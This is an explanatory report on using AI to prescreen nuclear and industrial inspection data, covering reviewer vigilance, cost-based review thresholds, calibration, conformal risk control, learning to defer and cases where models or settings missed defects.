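In the example inspection, 1 in 5,000 records contains a defect, compared with 19 in 3,000 flagged records, or about 1 in 158. A reviewer who reads 400 records in a shift would see one defect every 12 or 13 shifts without the AI and two or three per shift with it.

This ought to improve detection, because reviewers regularly see what a defect looks like and have more reason to suspect an ambiguous signal. If a signal is 200 times as likely to come from a crack as from harmless metal, a record with that signal has about a 4% chance of showing a crack when it comes from the unsorted records and about a 56% chance when the model has flagged it. The second figure holds only if the model didn't already use the same evidence to choose the record. If it did, the signal is weaker evidence than it seems.

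Defects are still rare among the flagged records, at one in 158 (0.63%), which is about how often ordinary breast screening finds cancer. In that low-prevalence setting, the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed 30% of cancers. If reviewers missed 30% of the 19 flagged defects in the example, prescreening would find about 13 of the 20 defects. If they missed only 12%, as the radiologists did when half the cases had cancer, it would find nearly 17. But for half the flagged records to contain defects, the AI would have to catch the same 19 defects with only 38 flags.

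*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) provides some evidence about much rarer targets, from millions of searches by players of a phone game about airport screening. Players found about 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only about 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised detection by roughly the same amount. If that pattern holds here, raising the frequency from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 158 should improve detection considerably. However, the players were amateurs, and many bags contained other targets, which kept them more alert than thousands of empty records would.

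The false flags are also harder to tell from real defects than ordinary sound records are, because the AI picks out records that resemble defects. But a flag also shows the reviewer where to look, which removes much of the searching. Flags could therefore increase or decrease the number of defects reviewers recognise, and none of these experiments measured the net effect on real inspection data. An operator should measure it with its own reviewers, using a realistic ratio of false flags to true ones. A test in which half the flags are real will almost certainly overstate how well the same people perform in service.

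### What helps reviewers

The most obvious way to keep reviewers from being led by an AI is to have them judge before they see its result. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. So answering first makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate, and it works best when someone else settles their disagreements with the AI.

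Under prescreening, the reviewer knows that the AI has flagged every record on the screen, so a fully independent reading is impossible. The software can still hide the score and the exact mark until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Hiding them would also give the reviewer a reason to look at the whole record.

Blind double reading has better support. Sanquist and Harrison cite a review in which various forms of it generally improved accuracy in radiology, and having specialists reread selected high-risk cases offered the best value. One inspection company they interviewed has two analysts read all encoded data without seeing each other's results. After the Shearon Harris miss, Duke Energy planned to keep teams of analysts apart while they reviewed data, according to AP's *NRC Minor Violation for Missed NC Nuke Plant Flaw*.

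Two reviewers working in separate rooms can still make the same mistake if they share a wrong idea. A second Palisades analyst with the same training and comparison scan might well have seen shrinkage too. When one reviewer dismisses a flag, the second should ideally come from another team and not know the first one's explanation. According to the NRC, the operator at Palisades later admitted that it had not rigorously challenged its contractor on analyst independence, so the plant's owner has to check that the analysts are actually independent.

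Reviewers also need to see the data around a flag. One examiner told Sanquist and Harrison that he first looks at the full circumference of a pipe to learn its normal noise level, which a small cropped image would not show him. Reviewers should also see data from several earlier inspections where it exists, since the growth at Palisades became obvious only over three outages. But it is better to hide the earlier verdicts at first, because an analyst who reads "weld shrinkage" in the last report is likely to reach the same verdict.

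How the software displays its marks matters too. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays. When the AI wrongly called an image normal, they missed about 33% of the abnormalities, compared with about 3% when they read without AI. When the AI also drew a box around anything it marked as suspicious, they missed about 21%. The sample was small, and radiologists shown the box still missed more than they did without AI, but the result suggests that a "normal" or "abnormal" label alone is a poor display.

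Requiring a written reason for each dismissal seems sensible, since there is some evidence for holding people accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy. General appeals to think harder are less effective. Sanquist and Harrison cite a review that found no evidence for training people to recognise and resist their own biases.

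Specific prompts look more promising. In a 1992 experiment that Sanquist and Harrison describe, Harris gave a simple checklist to 43 examiners, who carried out 257 weld inspections. The checklist told them to delay the decision until they had gathered all the data and reminded them which signal features to check. They performed 25% better than a group that used a standard approach. The examiners were handling probes themselves, so a reviewer of stored data would need a different list, but specific prompts should still help. A reviewer's reason for dismissing a signal should be one that another person can check, such as "the signal follows the weld and has the same shape at every angle", rather than just "harmless".

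Reviewers' time limits how many written reasons an operator can require. If each takes a minute, the 2,981 false flags in the example need about 50 hours, and reviewers under that pressure will soon paste in the same sentence every time. An operator could require full reasons only for high-scoring flags and those on which two readers disagree, and accept a click for the rest.

When defects are rare, reviewers need more evidence before they report one, and practice can counter this. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that short practice searches with many targets and full feedback reduced later misses of rare targets. People also made more false alarms, but in triage that is usually worth accepting for fewer misses. The practice set has to cover every kind of defect that might occur, or it may narrow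 reviewers' attention, as the training before Palisades did.

The evidence doesn't support a precise limit on session length. Mackworth's results would favour breaks within the first half hour, but the breast screening trial found no benefit from spreading out any fatigue within short batches. Drury and Watson, quoted by Sanquist and Harrison, recommend limiting continuous inspection when signals are rare, sessions are long and feedback is poor, and all three conditions apply to reviewing flags. Breaks should fall between data sets where possible, because radiologists who return to an interrupted image tend to spend less time on it. One ultrasonic examiner starts the whole data set again after an interruption. That is practical for a weld that takes 90 minutes to read but much less so for a list of 3,000 flags, so the software should divide such a list into batches that a person can finish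 in one sitting.

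## How should one decide which records a person must see?

A person should read a record if the loss that reading it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of reading it. That means reviewing a record when

*p* × *s* × *C*(miss) > *C*(review).

Here *p* is the probability that this record contains a defect, *s* is the chance that the reviewer recognises the defect, *C*(miss) is the cost of leaving the defect in service, and *C*(review) is the cost of one review. The rule compares two expected costs. Leaving the record unread costs *p* × *C*(miss) on average. Reading it costs *C*(review) plus *p* × (1 − *s*) × *C*(miss), because the reviewer may miss the defect.

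Suppose reviewers in the example inspection recognise 90% of defects and reviewing a record costs $5. One defect remains among the 97,000 unflagged records, so *p* averages about 1 in 97,000. Reviewing all of them would cost $485,000 and find 0.9 defects on average.

| Cost of a miss | Review when *p* exceeds | Expected loss prevented by reading all 97,000 | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $10 million | about 6 in 10 million | $9 million | Read everything |
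| $100,000 | about 1 in 18,000 | $90,000 | Leave the unflagged records |

The two options break even when a miss costs about $540,000. If reviewers recognise only half of the defects in unflagged records, the break-even point rises to about $970,000, but neither result in the table changes.

The result is more sensitive to the number of defects left in the unflagged records. If there are 10 instead of 1, reading all of those records prevents an expected loss of $900,000 even when each miss costs only $100,000, so the operator should read everything in that case too. The flagged records look the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a random audit sample, before relying on the figure of 1 in 97,000.

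That figure is also an average. Suppose the 5,000 records just below the threshold account for half of the remaining risk. Their average probability of being a miss is 1 in 10,000, which justifies reviewing them even if a miss costs $100,000, while the other 92,000 records can stay unread.

### When a miss costs $10 million

An operator facing the $10 million case may still have good reasons to use prescreening. For example, *s* can fall as the amount of reading grows. If people find 80% of the defects when they read all 100,000 records, they find 16 of 20, compared with about 17 under prescreening. The difference of 1.1 defects is worth $11 million. But this mainly supports reading the flagged records first and with full attention. If a separate team could then read the rest and find even half of the defects in them, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 million for $485,000.

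Another reason is that other safety barriers may catch what the inspection misses, as the visual inspection at Palisades did. If such barriers prevent 95% of the loss, the expected cost of a miss falls from $10 million to $500,000, slightly below the break-even point. The operator would need evidence that the barriers work on the kinds of defect the AI misses. Barriers that respond to leaks act late, since a crack has to go through the wall before it leaks.

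The last reason is a shortage of reviewers. Each review then takes time that the reviewer could have used to find defects elsewhere. Under the assumptions used earlier for combined arrangements, reviewers find about one extra defect per 3,200 readings when they read all the flagged records a second time, and one per 194,000 when they read the unflagged records. An operator with only a few thousand readings available should therefore use them on the flagged records. The unread records still aren't necessarily safe, and an expected loss of several million dollars would justify paying for more reviewers or a longer outage.

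### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule requires a probability, but a model produces a score. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequency of defects, so that about one in 1,000 records with a score of 0.001 contains a defect. Many triage models don't produce calibrated scores, because their developers train them on data with far more defects than a real inspection contains. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model that dismisses some screening mammograms unread. A quarter of the images in each training batch showed cancer, so the researchers treat the model's outputs as scores, not as probabilities of cancer.

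If training and use differ only in the share of records with defects, a simple correction works. Suppose half of the training records had defects and the model gives a new record a score of 0.4, which means odds of 2 to 3. The odds of a defect were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 4,999 in the example inspection. Multiplying 2/3 by 1/4,999 gives a probability of about 1 in 7,500. An operator who read the score as the probability of a defect would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 3,000.

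To check calibration, the operator takes records whose true condition is known, groups them by score, and compares the predicted share of defects with the actual share in each group. Recalibration doesn't always help. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which automated readings of retinal photographs a doctor should review. The paper tests temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on separate data, but the average gap between predicted and observed rates of abnormal images stayed at about 12 percentage points. A threshold of 1 in 18,000 is meaningless when errors are that large.

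Even a well-calibrated model's score is not enough to decide the $10 million case. At a probability of 6 in 10 million, an operator would expect one defect in 1.8 million records. Checking whether low-scoring records are that safe would take several million records whose condition is known, many times the number the example inspection produces. The operator has to read the low-scoring records or justify leaving them unread on grounds other than the score.

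### Different thresholds for different defects

Missing a deep crack may cost a hundred times as much as missing a shallow one, so the operator needs a separate probability for each kind of defect. To apply the rule, the operator calculates *p* × *s* × *C*(miss) for each kind, adds the results, and compares the sum with *C*(review).

Suppose record A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a deep crack that would cost $10 million to miss. Record B has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a shallow crack that would cost $100,000. With *s* at 0.9, reading A prevents an expected loss of $90 and reading B prevents $4.50. Only A is worth a $5 review, although B is five times as likely to contain a defect.

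Models also detect some kinds of defect better than others. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, trained and tested a neural network on scans of welds with saw cuts and thermal fatigue cracks. The network's accuracy depended heavily on the type, size and location of the flaw. They recommend reporting several measures, including the rates of false positives and false negatives, because overall accuracy can hide a bias.

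A low average error can also hide a few very large errors. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren describes a test of a small neural network at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. When the researchers trained it on few examples, it sometimes made errors far above the average, even with noise-free data. The data were synthetic, but Lindgren compares such outliers to missing a large flaw.

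An operator should start from the smallest flaw of each type that the inspection must not miss, and set the threshold so that the AI flags that flaw with the required probability of detection. If the model produces one score for all types, the most demanding type determines the threshold for all of them. This raises the number of false flags, which may be a reason to train a separate model for that type.

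### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person. Under the basic rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. In prescreening, the model's only decision on its own is that a record needs no review, and its chance of being wrong is *p*. It should therefore pass the record to a person when *p* exceeds *C*(review) / *C*(miss). This is the cost rule with *s* equal to 1, so it assumes a perfect reviewer.

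To apply the method, the operator ranks records by their probability of error, uses one set of data to choose the cut-off above which a person must see a record, and tests that cut-off on another set. The operator should report both the share of records the model decided and the error rate among them, because a model that decides many records may make a dangerous number of errors, while one that makes none may decide too few records to save much work.

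Sulman and colleagues trained a second model to predict when the first would make an unsafe decision, which meant misjudging whether an eye was normal or missing a disease. The first model made 229 unsafe decisions on 640 test images. When a doctor could review 20% of the images, choosing those where the first model was least confident caught 68 unsafe decisions. Choosing them with the second model caught 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain was clearer with a weaker first model, which made 280 unsafe decisions. The second model caught 119 of them, and ranking by confidence caught 88.

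Even the better method left 147 unsafe decisions unreviewed when used with the stronger model. The task was harder than looking for one kind of crack, because the model had to recognise many diseases and 79% of the images were abnormal. Still, a model's uncertainty about its decisions is a weak guide to which ones are wrong.

Shafie and colleagues tested an arrangement closer to prescreening. They used a fifth of the cases to find the highest threshold that kept at least 98% of cancers for human reading, then applied it once to the remaining cases. Among 4,797 examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador, the model dismissed 19.7%. With 99% confidence, fewer than 0.70% of the dismissed examinations had cancer, which is the bound that one missed cancer among about 947 dismissals would give. On a second dataset, from the United States and Australia, the model dismissed 14.3%.

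These shares are far below the 97% that the example inspection leaves unread. The test was also less precise than the 98% target suggests, because the Canadian cases used to choose the threshold included only about 30 cancers. Missing one would have reduced the detected share to 97%, so meeting the target required missing none.

The same study shows why an operator shouldn't choose a triage model by the area under its ROC curve. On the second dataset, the researchers' model had the smallest area of the five versions they compared, yet it dismissed the most examinations at the 98% target. The area reflects performance at every threshold, but safe dismissal depends mostly on the few cancers that the model scores lowest.

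### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces Chow's perfect reviewer with one who can make mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly train a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which learns from examples of an expert's past decisions when to hand that expert a case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) assigns a fixed penalty to each case handed over, plus a second penalty if the expert is wrong. In triage, the fixed penalty corresponds to *C*(review) and the second to *C*(miss).

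The chance that a reviewer recognises a defect, *s*, now depends on the record. Suppose two records each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a defect that costs $100,000 to miss. A reviewer would recognise the defect 90% of the time in the first record, where the signal is clear, but only 20% of the time in the second, where noise from a weld hides it. Reading the first record prevents an expected loss of $9 and reading the second prevents $2, so if reading a record costs $5, only the first is worth reading.

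This result is correct if the only choice is whether to read the record, but it could mislead an operator. The second record goes unread because a person would probably miss the defect, which is still just as likely to be there. The operator should also consider a new scan, a different probe or a specialist, each with its own cost and its own *s*. Otherwise, the method directs people away from the places where both the AI and the reviewer perform badly.

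Sulman and colleagues cite a medical example of this approach, CoDoC, which learned when to pass a case to a clinician and reportedly improved the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Industrial inspection offers much less data to learn from. If a reviewer misses 10% of flagged defects, an operator needs about 1,000 flagged defects to observe 100 misses, and the example inspection provides only 19. A realistic version of the approach would estimate *s* for a few broad groups of defects, such as shallow cracks near welds, by testing reviewers on known flaws.

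Those estimates can also become outdated, because reviewers tire, learn and change jobs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) address this problem. Until such methods are shown to work on inspection data, an operator should measure *s* under the conditions in which reviewers work, including night shifts.

### Conformal risk control

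Conformal risk control lets an operator set a limit on the miss rate directly, without estimating costs or calibrating probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any trained model. To use it for triage, an operator would take these steps:

1. Freeze the model and collect *n* records with known flaws that played no part in training. These are the calibration flaws.
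2. For each possible threshold, calculate *R*, the share of these flaws that the model would leave unflagged.
3. Choose a maximum miss rate, *α*.
4. Use the highest threshold that satisfies

*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R* + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

*B* is the largest possible loss on one flaw. It equals 1 here, because the AI either flags a flaw or misses it. If the AI misses *k* of the *n* calibration flaws, the condition becomes (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*. The expected miss rate on the next flaw is then at most *α*.

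With 40 calibration flaws and no misses, the left side is 1/41, or 2.4%. No threshold can support a lower limit with so few flaws, however well the model performs on them, because the next flaw might score below all 40. If all 41 flaws come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next flaw has a 1 in 41 chance of scoring below the rest. A limit of 5% allows one miss among the 40, and a limit of 10% allows three.

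In the example inspection, a miss rate of 2.4% would leave about half a defect unflagged on average. If the AI still flagged only 3% of the records, leaving the rest unread would be justified under the cost rule only if a miss cost less than about $1.1 million. At $10 million per miss, the expected miss rate would have to be below about 0.27%, which would require the AI to catch every one of about 370 calibration flaws. A threshold low enough to catch them all might also flag far more than 3% of the records.

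The guarantee covers an average over many possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set can have a higher miss rate. If the threshold sits at the lowest of 40 scores, there is a 5% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 7.2%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which also chooses a threshold from ranked scores but keeps the error below a limit with high probability. It suits an operator who inspects one reactor head and so can't rely on an average over hundreds.

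### Why the guarantee may fail

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration flaws and the next flaw were equally likely to arrive in any order. Inspection data can violate this assumption. Saw cuts in a test block may return clearer signals than service cracks. The calibration set may contain only flaws that somebody found, which are probably easier to detect than missed flaws. A new probe or a new form of corrosion can also make future flaws unlike past ones.

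Forty records of the same crack don't count as 40 flaws, because they resemble each other more than records of separate cracks would. Shafie and colleagues faced this problem with several images per woman, so they combined each woman's images into a single score and calculated their bound using whole examinations, not individual images.

The most recent medical test shows that a failure of exchangeability can raise the rate of unsafe acceptances. Sulman and colleagues set a limit of 5% on unsafe decisions accepted without review. On test images from the same dataset, the rate was 5.5%, close to the limit. On photographs from a different population and different cameras, the rate rose to 6.8%, even though the system sent 87.4% of these images to a doctor.

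The overshoot looks small because that figure is a share of all images. The system accepted only 12.6% of them, so more than half of the decisions it accepted were unsafe. Some of these errors may come from the outside dataset's unreliable labels. Even so, an operator should check whether a guaranteed rate is a percentage of all records or only of the unread ones, because a rate that is low across all records can be high among those nobody reads.

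A guarantee over all defects can also fail for the rare ones. In *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) have defect detection in mind, though they tested their method on medical images and street scenes. With a 10% limit on the missed share of a polyp's area, the standard method missed about 8% on average but about 25% in the worst size group. It failed on the larger polyps, which were too rare to affect the average much.

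Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this only if each group has enough examples. In the street scenes, where some groups had few calibration images, separate thresholds made the software mark areas about 50 times as large as the real objects. Similarly, if an operator divided 40 calibration flaws into four types of 10, the lowest limit the data could support for each type would be 1/11, or 9.1%. Combes and colleagues instead give rare or severe groups more weight in a single calculation. This reduced the worst group's loss on the polyps to about 12%, but it controls a weighted average and doesn't guarantee the limit for each group.

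Better training can reduce the false calls that a strict limit on misses produces. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh et al., 2025) included the risk limit in the training of a tumour detection model, instead of only choosing a threshold afterwards. This lowered the false positive rate by 23 to 42% on average while still controlling the miss rate.

Researchers have also begun to adapt the method to industrial images. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended it to models that both find and locate objects; one co-author works for the French railway company SNCF. In *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees*, Shen and Liu (2025) applied it to photographs of steel surfaces and report that it kept errors within the chosen limit. One error they control is the share of marked pixels that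 are not defective. That share can rise or fall as the software marks more pixels, but the original proof requires a loss that never rises as more pixels are marked. Triage avoids this problem because a miss rate meets the requirement.

In the original polyp test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the software failed to mark an average of 9.9% of polyp pixels. An average of 10% could mean that the software outlined 90% of every polyp or that it missed one polyp in ten completely, so for triage an operator should count whole defects instead of pixels.

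### Records that need review whatever their score

A model's score for a record means little if the record differs from the data used to test the model. Lindgren's slides on aviation, *Intelligence Augmentation for Aviation-based NDE Data* (2023), list poor decisions in untrained scenarios among the drawbacks of AI. An operator therefore needs triggers that send such records to a person even when the model gives them a low score.

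**Poor or missing data.** In an encoded examination, the software can easily detect missing data by comparing the probe positions that the procedure requires with those that have a valid signal, if the encoder is accurate. Weak signals need more care. In reactor head data, the wave along the inner surface may disappear because the probe has lost contact with the metal or because a crack has interrupted the wave. The software should send such a stretch of data to a person, who can order a new scan, and should never automatically discard it as bad data.

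For images, Sulman and colleagues calculate nine features, including sharpness and contrast. They combine these into a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from typical ones, allowing for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Any image whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the validation data goes to a doctor before the model reads it. The same cut-off would send roughly 1,000 ordinary records to reviewers in the example inspection.

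This check matters because a model may not become more uncertain when the data get worse. On severely blurred images, 72% of the model's decisions were unsafe, but the average predicted risk fell from 0.36 to 0.13. The check reduced the highest rate of unsafe acceptances for any type of damage tested from 53% to 28% with the stronger model, and from 60% to 8% with the weaker one. It often failed to detect a severe loss of contrast. All the damage was artificial, so the check could perform differently on real damaged images.

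**Unfamiliar geometry or equipment.** The most dependable check here is a list of the component designs, probes, settings and software versions covered by the model's tests. A person reads any record whose details don't match an entry on the list. The list should also cover how the data is processed, since Sun and colleagues found that inconsistent preprocessing had a major effect on accuracy. It should include repairs and modifications too, which Lindgren lists among the sources of variation in aircraft structures. The check fails when someone enters the wrong details or doesn't record a change.

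An out-of-distribution detector is meant to identify unfamiliar data from the data themselves. It may measure the distance from the training examples, or run the model many times with small random changes and measure how much the results vary. Sulman and colleagues tried the second approach on the outside photographs, and the measured uncertainty was slightly lower than on familiar ones. Their trained risk predictor gave the outside photographs higher risks on average, but it was little better than chance at identifying wrong decisions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.56 (0.5 is chance).

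A detector of this kind can therefore flag a batch as unusual and still fail to pick out the dangerous records in it. When it flags a batch, people should read every record in it. The lack of a flag is only weak evidence that the records are safe, particularly when a new kind of crack appears in otherwise familiar metal, because most of the record will look normal.

The flag rate across a whole inspection is another warning sign. When EPRI tested its reactor head model on data from an inspection setup that was underrepresented in training, the model flagged 13% of the data, including all the flawed regions, so it erred on the safe side. An unusually low flag rate deserves at least as much attention, because bad data can also lower the predicted risk, as happened with the blurred retinal images.

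**Change since the last inspection.** The software aligns two scans by probe position and measures the difference between their signals. To decide how large a difference should trigger human review, the operator scans unchanged metal several times and measures how much the signal varies. Suppose repeat scans differ by up to 10% and a crack's signal grows by 5% between outages. A comparison with the previous outage will miss the growth, as happened at Palisades, but a comparison with data from three outages back will show it.

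Poor alignment of data from different outages can create false changes or hide real ones, and a different probe makes the comparison harder to interpret. In 2022, EPRI identified easier comparison between outages as an area for further development. Comparison should only add records to the review list, never remove them, because a signal that has hardly changed can still come from a long crack, as at Comanche Peak.

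**Components whose failure is intolerable.** This trigger uses a list of components that engineers draw up by analyzing what would happen if each one failed, so it needs no model. The cost rule leads to the same answer, because a very large *C*(miss) pushes the threshold below any probability that the operator could verify. With a fixed list, nobody has to put a price on a death or defend an estimate of one in a billion. The list is only as good as the failure analysis behind it, so engineers should revise it when a component's role or condition changes. If 2,000 of the unflagged records in the example come from such components, reading them costs $10,000.

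**Disagreement between models** can trigger human review. A second model reads every record, and a person reviews any record that only the second model flags. Suppose the second model flags 3% of the 97,000 unflagged records. Reviewing those roughly 2,900 records costs about $14,500. If there is a 30% chance that they include the remaining defect, reviewing them prevents an expected loss of $27,000, even if a miss costs only $100,000. The trigger therefore pays for itself, although reading all the unflagged records doesn't.

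The 30% figure comes from the retinal study, where the second model made a safe decision in 69 of the 229 cases in which the first made an unsafe one. Both were unsafe in the other 160, and comparing their decisions can expose such a case only if they made different mistakes. When the first model was strong, checking for disagreement as well as the model's own uncertainty helped barely more than checking uncertainty alone, but it helped considerably more when the first model was weaker. An operator should measure the benefit on known flaws before paying for a second model.

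Together, the triggers can add thousands of records to the review list, and an unusual inspection may set off several at once. The operator should decide in advance who will read the extra records and how to fit that work into the outage schedule. Otherwise, staff under time pressure could easily relax the triggers until the list is short enough to finish in a shift, even though the scores are least trustworthy when an inspection sets off many triggers.

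## What goes wrong when unflagged records are treated as cleared?

A reviewer can quickly correct the AI's error when it flags sound metal, by opening the record, recognising an echo from a weld and dismissing it. But if the AI fails to flag a crack under prescreening, nobody opens the record, so readers have no chance to disagree about it and the inspection finishes on schedule. In the example inspection, reviewers will deal with all 2,981 false calls, but the one missed defect will stay unknown until it leaks or someone examines the same spot for another reason.

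False flags are easier to notice than missed defects, and this also affects how people adjust the system. Suppose staff raise the threshold and the number of flags falls from 3,000 to 2,000. At $5 a review, they save $5,000 and can show the saving at once. If the change also misses two defects, the only visible sign is that reviewers confirm 17 defects instead of 19, which looks like ordinary variation. People will keep complaining about false flags but almost never about misses, so staff will mostly face pressure to raise the threshold.

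### Data unlike the training data

A model can lose sensitivity through distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test it and the data it receives in use. In NRC-sponsored work that PNNL presented at an EPRI conference in June 2025, researchers trained a neural network on ultrasonic images of a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 100 mm long and 30% of the plate's thickness in depth. They then tested it on a section of pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks, which form when metal heats and cools repeatedly. The network flagged none of the 128 images that showed a crack and none of the 352 that didn't. Its accuracy was therefore 73%, the share of images without a crack.

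The deepest crack went about two thirds of the way through the pipe wall, more than twice the relative depth of the saw cuts. But the 128 images show only three cracks, so the test is less conclusive than it looks. A model that finds 60% of such cracks would miss all three about 6% of the time.

Other results show that a model trained on saw cuts can find fatigue cracks. A network trained on the same plate was tested on a different pipe section, which contained three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts. It flagged 262 of the 270 flawed images and made no false calls. In *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024) found that a model trained on saw cuts did well on both kinds of flaw, while one trained on fatigue cracks did poorly on both. Realistic cracks alone therefore don't make a good training set. When the researchers retrained the weaker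 model with high-quality saw cut data, it performed well on other saw cuts.

*Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals* (Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues, 2025) reports more success. The researchers trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one of four weld specimens and tested them on the other three. They obtained good results by carefully choosing which signal features the models used. Models can therefore transfer between specimens, but the name of the flaw type doesn't reliably indicate whether a particular model will. An operator has to test the model on known flaws in the kind of component it will screen.

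If an operator had used the failed network for prescreening, the reviewers would have received an empty list, which might have made someone suspicious. In a real inspection, reviewers may have no such warning. If a model in the example still flagged 3% of the sound records but missed all 20 defects, the number of flags would fall only from 3,000 to 2,981.

### Defects nobody expected

A new kind of damage can appear in a component that the model otherwise handles well. Costello (2004) reported one such case, at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, to the International Atomic Energy Agency on behalf of the NRC. Unit 2 received new steam generators in December 2003. The following February, a small leak grew from about 0.7 to 11 gallons a day within 38 minutes, and the operators shut the reactor down.

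Inspectors had detected a dent in the leaking tube before the steam generator entered service. The dent's signal looked slightly like a flaw but had hardly changed since. Investigators concluded that a screw in the packing crate had probably damaged the tube. They obtained a similar signal by driving a wood screw through a piece of wood into a sample tube. The factory had already scrapped one tube because of a packing screw, but nobody had specifically told the inspectors at the plant.

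A model trained on corrosion cracks and wear would have had no example of a screw hole. It might still have flagged the dent, since a new kind of defect can resemble an old one, but nobody could have predicted that from its sensitivity to cracks. People at Palo Verde were no better prepared, but they could have been if someone had passed on what the factory knew. A frozen model can't use such a warning, so the operator would have to send every dent to a person, whatever score the model gave it.

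Anomaly detection is a partial answer because it looks for departures from normal data and depends less on examples of each defect. In the PNNL work, an anomaly detection model found 268 of 269 flawed images on the second pipe section, but it also flagged 183 of the 327 sound ones. At that rate, reviewers in the example inspection would have to read about 56,000 records, which would eliminate most of the benefit of triage.

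### Metal the model never saw

Software can only flag a signal that the probe recorded. In *The Effects of ID Magnetite Deposits*, Lepine and Obrutsky (2008) describe how magnetite, an iron oxide that builds up inside the steam generator tubes of Canadian CANDU reactors, shields the metal from the eddy current probe. This makes the probe less sensitive to flaws, yet inspectors typically assess its performance on clean laboratory samples. *The Impact of Magnetite Deposits on Steam Generator Inspections*, also by Lepine and Obrutsky, reports that in extreme cases the deposits prevent inspection with these probes.

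If the software sorts records only into flagged and unflagged, it will count a stretch of tube without usable data as unflagged. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 records in the example have no usable signal and contain defects at the average rate. They would hold 0.4 defects on average, all undetectable. The other 98,000 records would hold 19.6, of which the model would miss about one. The unusable records would therefore account for nearly 30% of the expected misses, despite being only 2% of the total. The share could be higher, because deposits that obscure the signal can also make a tube more susceptible to corrosion.

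EPRI published a specification for checking eddy current data during the inspection so that crews can schedule another scan of any tube with unacceptable data. If a second scan isn't possible, the affected stretch of tube should go in a separate "not inspected" category, and an engineer should decide whether the plant can operate with it uninspected.

### A 13-millimetre gap

Wrong settings can have the same effect as missing data, even when the data are good. This happened in the steam generators at Shearon Harris in 2003, nine years before analysts there missed the crack in the reactor head. According to Costello, the plant's first reading of the eddy current data was manual and the second used software. To set up the software, staff divided each tube into five regions and entered their limits, but they mistakenly left out the stretch between 13 and 25 mm above the tubesheet, the thick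 plate that holds the ends of the tubes.

In one tube, damage in this gap went an estimated 37% of the way through the wall. The software skipped it and the manual analysis missed it. The damage came from a loose piece of metal about 57 mm long, which was also visible on a video inspection from the same outage, but nobody noticed it. A leak appeared in a neighbouring tube in April 2004. By then the damage in the first tube had reached an estimated 66%.

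Correct settings would have revealed the damage next to the leaking tube, which could have prompted a search for the cause of that damage. They would not have revealed a problem in the leaking tube itself, because it had no detectable damage in 2003.

The software had passed a demonstration on data specific to the plant. None of the flaws in that data lay in the missing stretch, so the software could pass without analysing it. Comparing the total length of tube that the software analysed with the length that the probe scanned would have caught the error. The operator should run this check after every change of settings, and place at least one known flaw in each region, including near the boundaries.

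### The same miss at every inspection

Operators often repeat inspections to make up for imperfect ones. If each inspection misses a random 10% of defects, three inspections leave 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, undetected. A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, gives the same data the same score every time. If it misses defects because they produce a type of signal it never learned, 10% will still be undetected after the third inspection, unless the defects change.

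Reality probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the plant has 1,000 defects that do not grow and repairs every one it finds. The middle row of the table assumes that the model can never detect 50 of these defects and misses about 5% of the others by chance at each inspection.

| Pattern of misses | Left after one inspection | After two | After three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All by chance | 100 | 10 | 1 |
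| Half of the first misses are permanent | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| All permanent | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even in the mixed case, three inspections leave 50 times as many defects undetected as the simple multiplication predicts. This matters most where engineers space inspections so that several will take place before a growing crack becomes dangerous.

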